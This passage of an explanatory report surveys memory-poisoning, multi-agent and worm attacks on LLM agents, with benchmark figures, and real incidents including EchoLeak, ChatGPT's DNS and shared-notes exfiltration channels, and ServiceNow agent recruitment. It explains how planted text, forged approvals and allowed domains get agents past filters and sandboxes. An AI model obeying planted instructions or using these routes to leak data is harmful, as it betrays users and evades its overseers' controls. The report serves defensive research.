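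Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, considered these conditions idealised and repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent. They used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and one pair of patients. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama, although Llama still accepted nearly every injection.

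The prompt holds a limited number of retrieved records, so legitimate records can displace poisoned ones. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, both kinds fit, and the attack's success rate rose again to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. These runs also used four attack questions instead of two, but that change had made little difference by itself.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their headline figures appear to. In the original tests, none of the harmless questions mixed in with the attack mentioned the target, so the poisoned records had little competition. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and above 95% for shopping. Harmless records therefore protect some agents much more than others.

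Sunil and colleagues argue that real healthcare systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. But their explanation suggests that this is true only when many records are similar to the later question, because only those compete with the poisoned one. A new patient has few such records, however large the store is. Similarly, a false note about Alder's everyday refunds would compete with many genuine ones, while a false note about a supplier Alder has just started using might have no competition.

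### Conversations, records and skills

Planted text can survive in several kinds of state. Session context is the earlier part of the current conversation. Memory records are separate notes that the agent finds by searching. Autoloaded files enter the prompt at the start of every session. Skills are reusable procedures that the agent loads for a certain type of task.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares session context, memory records and skills as kinds of state that can carry a delayed attack. In this attack, which the paper calls a Sleeper Attack, the attacker controls one tool result and the harmful action comes after the original request. Each of the 474 base cases had one version for each kind of state and a fourth in which the harm had to occur during the original request, making 1,896 cases in total. Seven models worked with simulated tools, whose outputs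 came from another language model. Fixed rules determined whether the harmful action took place.

The attacker planted one of three things. A dormant instruction stays inactive until a later request. An eliciting instruction makes the agent ask the user for a missing detail, which the agent then uses for the attacker. A corrupted fact, such as a wrong product number, misdirects an action that the user requested. The table gives the average success rate across the seven models, in per cent. The last row is the average of the other rows, weighted by their number of cases.

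| What the attacker plants | Harm in the same request | Session context | Memory record | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Eliciting instruction | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |
| All cases | 8 | 40 | 35 | 45 |

Skills were the weakest overall, and session context was the weakest for corrupted facts. A corrupted fact can work even if the model never follows an attacker's instruction. In one simulated shop, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product saved earlier, and the agent deleted the product whose number the attacker had supplied. At the support desk, the equivalent would be a genuine refund sent to the wrong bank account.

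The ranking varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6.2% of dormant instructions when the harm had to occur immediately, but 92.6% once they had become part of a skill. Llama 3.3 70B carried out none from skills and 42.0% from session context. Li and colleagues used a different text template for each combination of attack and state, which may explain some of the differences.

Corrupted facts in session context become less dangerous with time. Delaying the trigger to as late as the twentieth request reduced their success rate from 62.7% to 40.7% in session context, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills. New skills that an agent derives from harmful ones can also be harmful. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleting the harmful skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance, but deleting everything the agent had derived from them recovered more.

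The format of memory records also affects how easily untrusted content takes hold. In *MemPoison*, stores that kept incoming text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Summarised notes weakened some attacks, and stores that broke text into separate facts resisted attacks better still. But a summary can hide that a claim came from an outsider.

An attack that fails at first may still leave an instruction in the agent's memory. Dormant instructions led to a memory write in 84.1% of runs, but to harm in only 32.4%. Li and colleagues gave the agent another trigger, in a new session, for runs where the write had succeeded but the attack had failed. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the attack success rate among runs with a stored instruction rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. A test that includes only one later request can therefore miss much of the risk.

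A further test ran two models in OpenCode, an existing agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. Qwen3.5-Plus completed the whole attack in 40.0% of 150 tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 39.3%, so the effect doesn't depend on simulated tools.

### Files that load in every session

Xu and colleagues studied autoloaded files in CarryoverBench, a benchmark from October 2026. Its 101 attack tasks cover 12 kinds of personal-assistant work, such as email and banking. The outsider's only action is to plant text once in something the agent reads. In 35 tasks, the harm has to occur immediately. In 36, the attack passes through a memory file, and in 30, it passes through a list of scheduled tasks.

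The agent software, Nanobot, adds the memory file to the system prompt and instructs the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. It also runs the agent on a timer, every 30 minutes by default, and instructs it to carry out whatever is on the scheduled task list, with no user present. Both instructions are part of Nanobot's normal design, but they help the attacker.

After planting the content, the researchers started five new sessions and checked each one for the harmful action. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the tasks of that type.

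| Model | Harm at once | Schedule: planted | Schedule: acted, first → fifth session | Memory file: planted | Memory file: acted, first → fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| GLM-5 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 → 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 → 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 → 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 → 36.1 |
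| Qwen3 235B | 57.1 | 93.3 | 76.7 → 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 → 41.7 |

The planted items lost almost none of their effect over the five sessions because the files stayed the same. Xu and colleagues used the same follow-up request, on the topic of the planted text, in every memory-file session. They therefore treat their trigger rates for memory files as an upper bound on the rates for more varied requests. This limitation doesn't apply to scheduled tasks, which run regardless of what the user asks.

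GPT-5.4 and Claude were more vulnerable to attacks through the memory file, and the other three models to attacks through the schedule file. For GPT-5.4, though, the difference rests on only four successful attacks, three of 36 through the memory file and one of 30 through the schedule file.

In CarryoverBench, attacks through the memory file succeeded less often than immediate ones for every model, even counting success in any of the five sessions. Li and colleagues found the opposite on average, but their immediate attacks rarely worked, while those in CarryoverBench succeeded in 23 to 60% of tasks. The tasks and software also differed, so the two studies don't settle whether delay makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. But once an instruction is stored, it can act repeatedly without the attacker returning.

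A check at the last step can help. GLM-5 often acted on planted scheduled tasks, but in the memory-file tasks it tended to request the user's confirmation before sending data to an unfamiliar outside address, and it didn't send the data if the user didn't reply. This behavior also reduced its performance on legitimate work.

### How far current models resist

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the planted instructions in CarryoverBench. Whenever they did, they acted on them in at least one later session, so their resistance came almost entirely from not saving the text. In the Sleeper Attack tests, GPT-5.4 never followed a planted instruction from session context, but it used corrupted facts from session context in 51.3% of cases and from skills in 63.3%. Neither benchmark included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and good results on immediate injection wouldn't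 show how those models treat their own saved notes.

Warnings in the prompt gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues told three models to treat persistent files with caution. Claude then stored none of the planted items and GLM-5 very few, but attacks on Qwen3 through the memory file rose from 52.8% to 72.2%. No agent removed anything when told it could edit the files and remove suspicious entries. Labelling the files as untrusted reduced overall attack success for all three models, from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude and from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3. Nearly all of this reduction came from agents storing fewer items. The label seldom stopped an agent from acting on an item already in the file.

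The results also depended on the agent framework. In a second framework, Hermes, the success rate of attacks through the memory file fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude. Hermes scans memory for suspicious patterns, but the scanner matched none of the 89 files containing planted text. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models themselves, which more often recognised the text as untrusted when working with Hermes's larger set of tools.

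### Why filters miss a harmless-looking note

Oscar's claim about late refunds contains no threat, no dangerous code and no request to leak data. If Alder's manager wrote the same sentence, the assistant should save it. A filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases, and the harm depends on a refund request that no one has made yet.

An attacker can also split the content across several queries or records. *MemIncept* generates sets of queries that each look harmless but together steer the agent. Some attacks in *MemPoison* work only when the agent retrieves several plausible records together, which makes them harder to detect but also less reliable. A researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attack sequences, in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, reports that attacks could also escape evaluations that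 examined one step at a time if they changed behaviour slowly or waited for a trigger.

Dong and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o could detect MINJA's attack questions. With a prompt written for the hospital attack, it caught 261 of that attack's 270 questions but none of the 225 aimed at the other two agents. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On eICU, it caught 121 of 135 and flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones.

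False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are attacks. At the MIMIC-III rates, the filter would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 673 of the 990 harmless questions, so only about 1 flag in 76 would be correct. At the eICU rates, it would flag about 59 harmless questions, and about 1 flag in 8 would be correct. A reviewer could perhaps handle the eICU workload, but would probably stop reading the alerts at the MIMIC-III rates.

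Risk scores are a more flexible filter. Sunil and colleagues scored each candidate memory between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's own assessment of its answer, but the model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether a memory was safe. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates at the maximum score, and 54 of those were poisoned. A second check at retrieval would have let all of them through because it relied on the same scores.

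Forcepoint proposes scoring other signals as well. As TechRadar describes it, each memory records its source and whether a user confirmed it. The score rises if the wording is meant to shape future behaviour or if the memory names a supplier or contact the system hasn't seen before. Payment details receive extra weight, and a note that contradicts an existing one waits for the user's confirmation. The proposal comes from a vendor and has no published test results, but its source field and user confirmation add information beyond the memory's text, which Oscar can write as he likes.

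Filters are still worth using as a partial defence. Li and colleagues tested three defences, and the strongest used a small model to monitor tool results and block unsafe writes. It reduced attack success from 31.8% to 16.4%, averaged over four models. A filter also gives the operator a record of attempted writes and a reason to hold the riskiest ones for review. Alder could require a person to confirm any note that changes bank details or approval rules, while ordinary notes about chairs go straight into the store. The payment service would still need its own check for anything the filter missed.

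### Use outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test systems, and some of the attacks would be impractical elsewhere. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that required an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. Researchers have also demonstrated weaknesses in real products. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) covers MemoryTrap, a since-fixed vulnerability in Claude Code's memory.

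Businesses have already tried the technique for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source. Most were hidden behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the company's prompt already filled in, as if the user had typed it. All the prompts used words such as "remember" or "in future conversations", which a simple filter can find. Microsoft advises security teams to search for them.

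Microsoft says every attempt it counted involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers weren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations still came from security researchers. Neither account documents a criminal case, but a successful criminal attack could be hard to recognise because the harmful action may come weeks after the agent read the text that caused it.

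## What happens to identity when one agent hands work to another?

Suppose the support firm splits its assistant into a ticket agent, which reads and summarises customers' messages, and a refund agent, which issues refunds but never reads tickets. When Clara asks for help with Alder's refunds, the ticket agent reads Oscar's ticket, which falsely claims that a manager has approved his refund. The ticket agent then sends the refund agent a short message saying that Oscar's refund is approved and ready to pay.

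The refund agent sees only this message. The claim was suspicious in the ticket because a customer was vouching for himself, but in the summary it reads like a finding by another part of the firm's own system. This is laundering, which is any step, such as summarising, that hides an item's untrusted source and so makes the item look trusted. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems with no single human approving each step, so a person might not notice either.

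Before it pays, the refund agent needs to know three things:

- Which agent sent the message? The ticket agent did.
- For which user is that agent working? It is working for Clara.
- On whose instruction did it ask for this payment? It asked because of Oscar's ticket.

A delegated token with nested actor claims can record the first two answers, both of which are true here, but it has no field for the third.

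### A forged approval in a chain of four agents

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an approval inside such a chain is false. Their Supervisor, written in ordinary code, passes each task to a Researcher that retrieves documents, a Validator that reviews the task and an Executor that carries it out on a database of email records. The Researcher and the Validator both use Gemma 4 31B. The team ran 60 tasks (36 safe and 24 unsafe) three times in each condition, giving 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials per condition.

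Before acting, the Executor can require a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. It can also query a policy oracle, a separate program that looks up whether the action is allowed.

In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything without calling the model. They call this memory poisoning because the agents communicate through shared state, but it is cruder than planting a note for a later session. In the other attack, the Researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, much like Oscar's ticket. The table combines the results of the three runs.

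| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks that passed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | Off | 72 of 72 | 0 of 108 | 72 of 72 |
| Replaced Validator | On | 0 of 72 | 0 of 108 | 72 of 72 |
| Approval in a document | Off | 0 of 72 | 64 of 108 | 0 of 72 |
| Approval in a document | On | 0 of 72 | 53 of 108 | 0 of 72 |
| Approval in a document, with Observer | On | 0 of 72 | 8 of 108 | 3 of 72 |

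The last column gives the Judgment Bypass Rate, Safin and colleagues' term for the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack defeated or skipped the Validator's review. The replaced Validator's rate is 100% by design, since the replacement never reviews anything. The measure is still useful because it separates a failed review from a harmful action. An operator who counted only harmful actions would see zero in the second row and might conclude that the Validator was working.

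The researchers tested each check alone against an attacker who had the secret signing key, to find out which one had stopped the unsafe actions. The policy oracle alone stopped all of them. The token alone gave no protection, because anyone with the key can sign a false approval. Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment didn't test that. It also ran each condition only once, with 60 tasks.

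The oracle's perfect score also calls for some caution. In the main experiment, its policy was a copy of the correct answers, so the result shows only that the Executor followed the policy. The researchers then wrote a separate list of permitted actions and resources without using the answers, and again no unsafe task got through. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, and the list matched the correct answers on all 60 tasks.

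A list like this would also allow Oscar's refund, because it checks the type of action and the resource involved, and paying Alder's refunds is the refund agent's job. To catch the false claim, the policy would have to check whether a manager approved this particular refund.

The forged approval in a document never caused an unsafe action, even with both checks off. Instead, it led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks as well. The fall from 64 to 53 blocked tasks came from variation in the model's decisions between runs, not from the Executor's checks, which run only after the Validator has approved a task. For Alder, an attack like this could leave honest customers waiting for their money.

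The researchers reduced these false alarms by adding an Observer, an extra call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. However, the Validator approved three unsafe tasks, up from none, and only the Executor's checks stopped them. Safin and colleagues therefore treat the Observer as a way to keep legitimate work moving, not as a security control. In a separate test, the Observer distinguished all 60 forged cases from all 60 clean ones, but the study's forged approvals were conspicuous, and the Observer might miss subtler ones.

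### The ServiceNow ticket that recruited another agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find each other and share tasks. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had found a way to exploit this ability.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he submitted a ticket containing an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket.

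When the administrator used the categorising agent on the planted ticket, the platform brought in the record agent to do what the categorising agent couldn't. The record agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, according to AppOmni, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or sent data out by email where the customer had enabled email.

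Three defaults made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, the platform put agents deployed to the same assistant into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable. The agents also ran with the administrator's privileges, because the administrator had started the interaction. The access checks therefore verified that the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket, but did not verify who had written the instruction.

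ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. ServiceNow reasons in *Agentic AI security and governance* that agents operate "within the boundaries you define", so the customer chooses who can start an agent and what it can reach. By default, an agent takes on the identity of the person or component that invoked it, according to *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. This stops a low-privileged user from gaining extra rights just by starting an agent. For sensitive actions, customers can choose supervised mode, in which a person approves each step.

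AppOmni agrees that customers can control all of this in their settings, but objects that the defaults create the dangerous combination, often without customers realising that their agents form a team. It recommends supervised mode for powerful tools and separate teams for separate tasks, so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one. AppOmni has a commercial interest here, since that same month AppOmni (2025) announced a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for such attacks. But ServiceNow's own documentation confirms the identity rule that the attack relied on.

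AppOmni has the stronger case on the defaults. ServiceNow can reasonably say that no access check failed, but customers can set boundaries only if they understand what each setting does. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes a discoverable agent as one that the platform invokes when it matches a user's words. An administrator who read only that description wouldn't learn that another agent, steered by a ticket's contents, could also invoke it. ServiceNow does patch what it considers defects, and CyberScoop reports that the company fixed a separate vulnerability in its AI agents that AppOmni had found.

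Customers can also use role masking, which limits an agent to the roles that appear both among the user's own and on an approved list:

roles(agent) = roles(user) ∩ roles(approved).

ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* warns that without role masking, an agent inherits every role of the user who triggered it. A mask whose approved list left out the administrator role could have stopped the record agent from granting that role to an attacker. It might not have stopped the copying, because the record agent needs to read and update tickets for its normal work.

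Role masking doesn't apply to agents that run under their own fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. Customers can give such an agent more rights than the person invoking it. When it calls another agent, the platform checks the AI user's right to make that call, not the original person's. Suppose Ana starts an agent that runs as an AI user with access to every refund queue. The next agent in the chain would accept a call that Ana could not have made herself, and no check would fail. Tools run under the identity of whatever called them, so Ana's rights don't limit them either.

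ServiceNow also plans a check that resembles the policy oracle, according to *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, an article by ServiceNow employee MdKamranA. If a prompt claims that a manager has approved a $10,000 reimbursement, the software would look for the approval in the workflow system and block the request if it found none. This would guard against forged approvals, but only for actions whose approvals are recorded.

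### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

The attack on ServiceNow ended once the agents had carried out the planted instruction. If planted text also leads an agent to copy that text to a place where another agent will read it, the attack can continue without further action by the attacker. Researchers call this a worm, after the older programs that copy themselves between computers.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested worms on three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. In the attack they describe, an agent writes untrusted text to a file, a model later reads the file, and an agent then takes a high-risk action. Days can pass between these events.

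In each framework, a single message from an outsider infected a chain of three agents with no further human involvement. A chain also crossed from one framework to another through a shared messaging channel. In one test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands, which carried out the instructions with its own permissions. Those permissions were genuine, and the agent had treated the other agent's message as a legitimate part of its work.

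Ordinary permissions gave only partial protection. An infected agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but couldn't spread the text, while one that couldn't write files could pass the text on but didn't keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented much of the agent's useful work. Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, and they leave detailed success rates to a later version of the paper.

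*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests more recent models and reports fuller measurements. It simulates people who each have a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't contact each other, but their users exchange reports and other documents. An assistant reads a poisoned document, saves the attacker's goal to memory and later includes that goal in a document it writes for someone else. In the main version, infected assistants also send new documents to an outside service run by the attacker, which restores any of the attacker's text lost in copying.

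Each model ran in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants, with each simulation starting from one poisoned document. A hop is one infection in a chain, so a chain of four hops includes four assistants.

| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Runs reaching two hops | Runs reaching four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 92% | 61% |
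| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. The study therefore also estimates the probability *p* that a chain continues after each hop. If *S*(*h*) is the share of runs that reach hop *h*, then

*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × *p*^(*h* − 1).

For GPT-5.6 Luna, *S*(1) is 0.80 and *p* is 0.71, so the predicted share reaching four hops is 0.80 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.29, slightly above the observed 0.24. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *S*(1) is 1.00 and *p* is 0.98, so the predicted share is about 0.94, far above the observed 0.76. When the simulation ended, nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chains were still active or had run out of assistants to infect.

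In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, the attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants even with GPT-5.6 Luna. A few widely read documents caused many of the infections. One caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because a document still in circulation can reinfect it.

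These rates come from attacks that the researchers tuned to each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop. The main attack also works only if the assistants can send files to unfamiliar outside addresses. A list of approved addresses would block that route. The assistants would then have to copy the text from memory, losing more of it at every hop.

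There is little evidence so far of worms doing harm outside such experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks. The injections spread into emails, files and Slack messages, but OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls.

### A defence that labels what agents have read

Zha and Wang propose to break the sequence of write, read and action by tracking taint, a label for content that came from an untrusted source or from a model that had read such content. This is a form of information-flow control. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, applies different rules to different kinds of content:

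- Agents can't change the files that define their identity and standing rules.
- The runtime won't load a tainted file into a model's context while that agent can still take high-risk actions. Ordinary programs can still check the file and report a limited result, such as an error code.
- New notes go into a holding area. A note enters trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source, scope and lifetime, and free-form instructions don't qualify.
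- After a model reads an untrusted web page, email or message from another agent, the runtime blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval.

The model can't remove a taint label, even if an attacker persuades it that a message is safe. Zha and Wang prove that worms can't complete the sequence under these rules. The block on reading applies to untrusted text that returns through a file, and the block on actions applies to text that arrives from outside for the first time. The proof assumes that the runtime sees every relevant read and action and that labels survive between sessions. In tests on one of the three frameworks, the rules stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated.

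Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued as before, but they give no figures for delays or wrongly blocked actions. The rule on messages could be burdensome at the support desk because the refund agent learns about each case from the ticket agent, whose messages derive from customers' tickets. Every payment would therefore need approval or some other check outside the model. These checks would stop Oscar, but they would also remove much of the reason for having a refund agent.

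*Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests a partial defence that needs fewer resources, a classifier that checks each new memory for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions. Like other filters on saved notes, it infers origin from the text alone.

### What a signature on a message proves

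If the ticket agent signs its messages, the refund agent can reject an impostor and detect any change made in transit. If it also receives a delegated token, it can confirm that the ticket agent is working for Clara. The signature also helps an investigator trace a bad request back through the chain. Neither measure would have stopped the attack on ServiceNow, where the agents and the administrator were genuine. In the simulations with shared documents, the infected documents would have carried valid signatures even if each assistant had signed everything it wrote.

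A signature can't show that the signing agent had a good reason for its request. For the most important actions, the firm can check the reason independently. The ticket agent could send only a case number, and the payment service could look up the manager's approval in Alder's records. This works only if no agent that reads tickets can write to the approval field. If one can, Oscar's ticket could lead that agent to record a false approval, which the payment service would accept.

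## What has gone wrong in deployed products?

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. Neither an attack nor the language model caused this. Several later failures did involve misleading a model, but the evidence for these comes from researchers' demonstrations, not from known victims.

### Replies that reached the wrong user

ChatGPT's servers cache user information to avoid querying the database for every request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to the open-source library that connected the servers to this cache. Each request took an open connection from a shared pool, sent a query, read the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If a request was cancelled between the query and the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

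Suppose Ana and Ben use a service with this fault. Ana opens her account page and closes it just after the server has asked the cache for her details. Ben's request then gets the same connection and reads the reply to Ana's request. Usually the server would expect a different type of data, so Ben would see an error. If the type matched, his page would show Ana's details as his own.

OpenAI triggered the incident with a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that caused a surge in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card, but never the full number. The service sent some subscription emails to the wrong users, and a subscriber who opened the subscription page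 during those hours might also have seen someone else's details. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data revealed to someone else.

The failure was in the connection between the server and the cache. Including the user or tenant in the cache key would not have helped, because the server requested the correct entry each time but received the response to a different request. OpenAI sent a patch to the library's maintainers and added a check that data returned by the cache matches the requesting user. This check catches mismatched data whatever the cause, as long as the data's recorded owner is correct.

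In June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, told customers that a bug in its new MCP server could have shown some of one organisation's information to MCP users at other organisations. Only customers using the MCP server were at risk. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and did not blame an attacker. Its report of possible exposure doesn't establish that anyone read another organisation's data. Asana published much less about the cause than OpenAI had, so other developers can learn little about which check was missing.

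### EchoLeak and the email nobody had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's emails, files and other work data. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the user an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email while gathering material for an answer, which put the email's instructions in the same context window as internal data. The instructions led the model to include internal data in its output in a form that left the company automatically. The victim did not have to click on anything. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past three defences: Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, a mechanism that removes outside links from answers, and a list of domains that the page may contact. It got past the list by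 sending the data through a Microsoft domain that the list allowed.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". Copilot acted as a confused deputy for the sender of an email. A tenant filter would not have stopped this, because Copilot was reading data that the victim was allowed to see. The failures came before the search, when an outsider's text gained influence over the model, and after it, when the model's output could leave the company unchecked.

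GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for the Copilot flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw affects resources outside the vulnerable component's area of control, while NIST did not. The scoring system was designed for ordinary software, and it is hard to say where Copilot's area of control ends when its job is to read everything its user can read.

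Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Microsoft runs the service, so customers did not have to install anything. The public record doesn't describe what Microsoft changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the patch blocks only this route or a wider class of attacks.

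Aim Labs warns that any application that relies on an LLM and accepts untrusted input might be open to similar attacks. This fits the research on prompt injection. Aim Labs also says that existing public guardrails don't prevent these attacks, but it sells its own guardrail and so has a commercial interest in this claim.

### Two ways out of ChatGPT's containers

ChatGPT runs code for users in a container, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. This should keep a user's data inside even if someone tricks the model into trying to send it out. In 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point described two gaps in the isolation.

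Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in ChatGPT that led to the public internet. OpenAI had blocked ordinary outgoing connections but not DNS lookups, which find the numerical address behind a website's name. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) identifies the method as DNS tunnelling, in which a program hides data inside the names it looks up, and whoever runs the server that answers those lookups can read it.

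An attacker could have used this gap to leak the messages and uploaded files of anyone who pasted in a single malicious prompt or opened a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February, more than a month before Check Point published its report.

The other gap let data pass between accounts. Check Point Research published this finding by Alexey Bukhteyev on 8 September 2026. Code often needs extra software packages, which a container can't download from the internet, so OpenAI provided them through an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but all of them could reach this service. The service let a container attach short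 notes, called properties, to a stored item. Any other container could read these notes, and data too long for one note could be split across several.

The credentials in each container were meant for fetching packages, but they also allowed changes to these notes, according to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*. Changing them required no stolen password or extra privileges. The credentials granted too much access to a part of the system that a developer might not think of as storing user data.

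To exploit the gap, an attacker still had to get an instruction into the victim's session, for instance through a shared conversation or a malicious custom version of ChatGPT. Following that instruction, the model checked the shared notes for further orders while it answered the user's question. It carried out those orders with whatever access the session had and left the results in the notes, where the attacker's own session could collect them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker within a single turn, while the victim saw only an ordinary answer.

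Check Point uses the term "coerced insider" for an assistant that someone has manipulated into misusing its legitimate access. The attack worked only if the victim received the planted instruction, so a stranger could not pick any account and read its email. What the attacker could steal depended on which apps the victim had connected, but even someone with no connected apps could lose what they had typed into the conversation.

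This attack needed both failures, the shared notes and the planted instruction. The shared notes alone would have let two account holders exchange messages in secret, but neither could have taken anything from a third person. Without the shared notes, the planted instruction might still have led the model to read the victim's email, but the model would have needed another way to send it to the attacker. The attacker did not need to run a server to receive the data, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

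OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service instance involved. This closed the channel, and the February fix had closed the previous one, but neither change stops a model from following a planted instruction. Giving the containers read-only access to packages would also have closed the channel. The support firm would face the same risk if containers working for Alder and Birch shared a package service, and testing only the ticket database would not reveal it.

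### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that began when a user asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent noticed that some packages were missing and offered to install them, and the user approved. One package contained a script that ran automatically during installation with the user's permissions.

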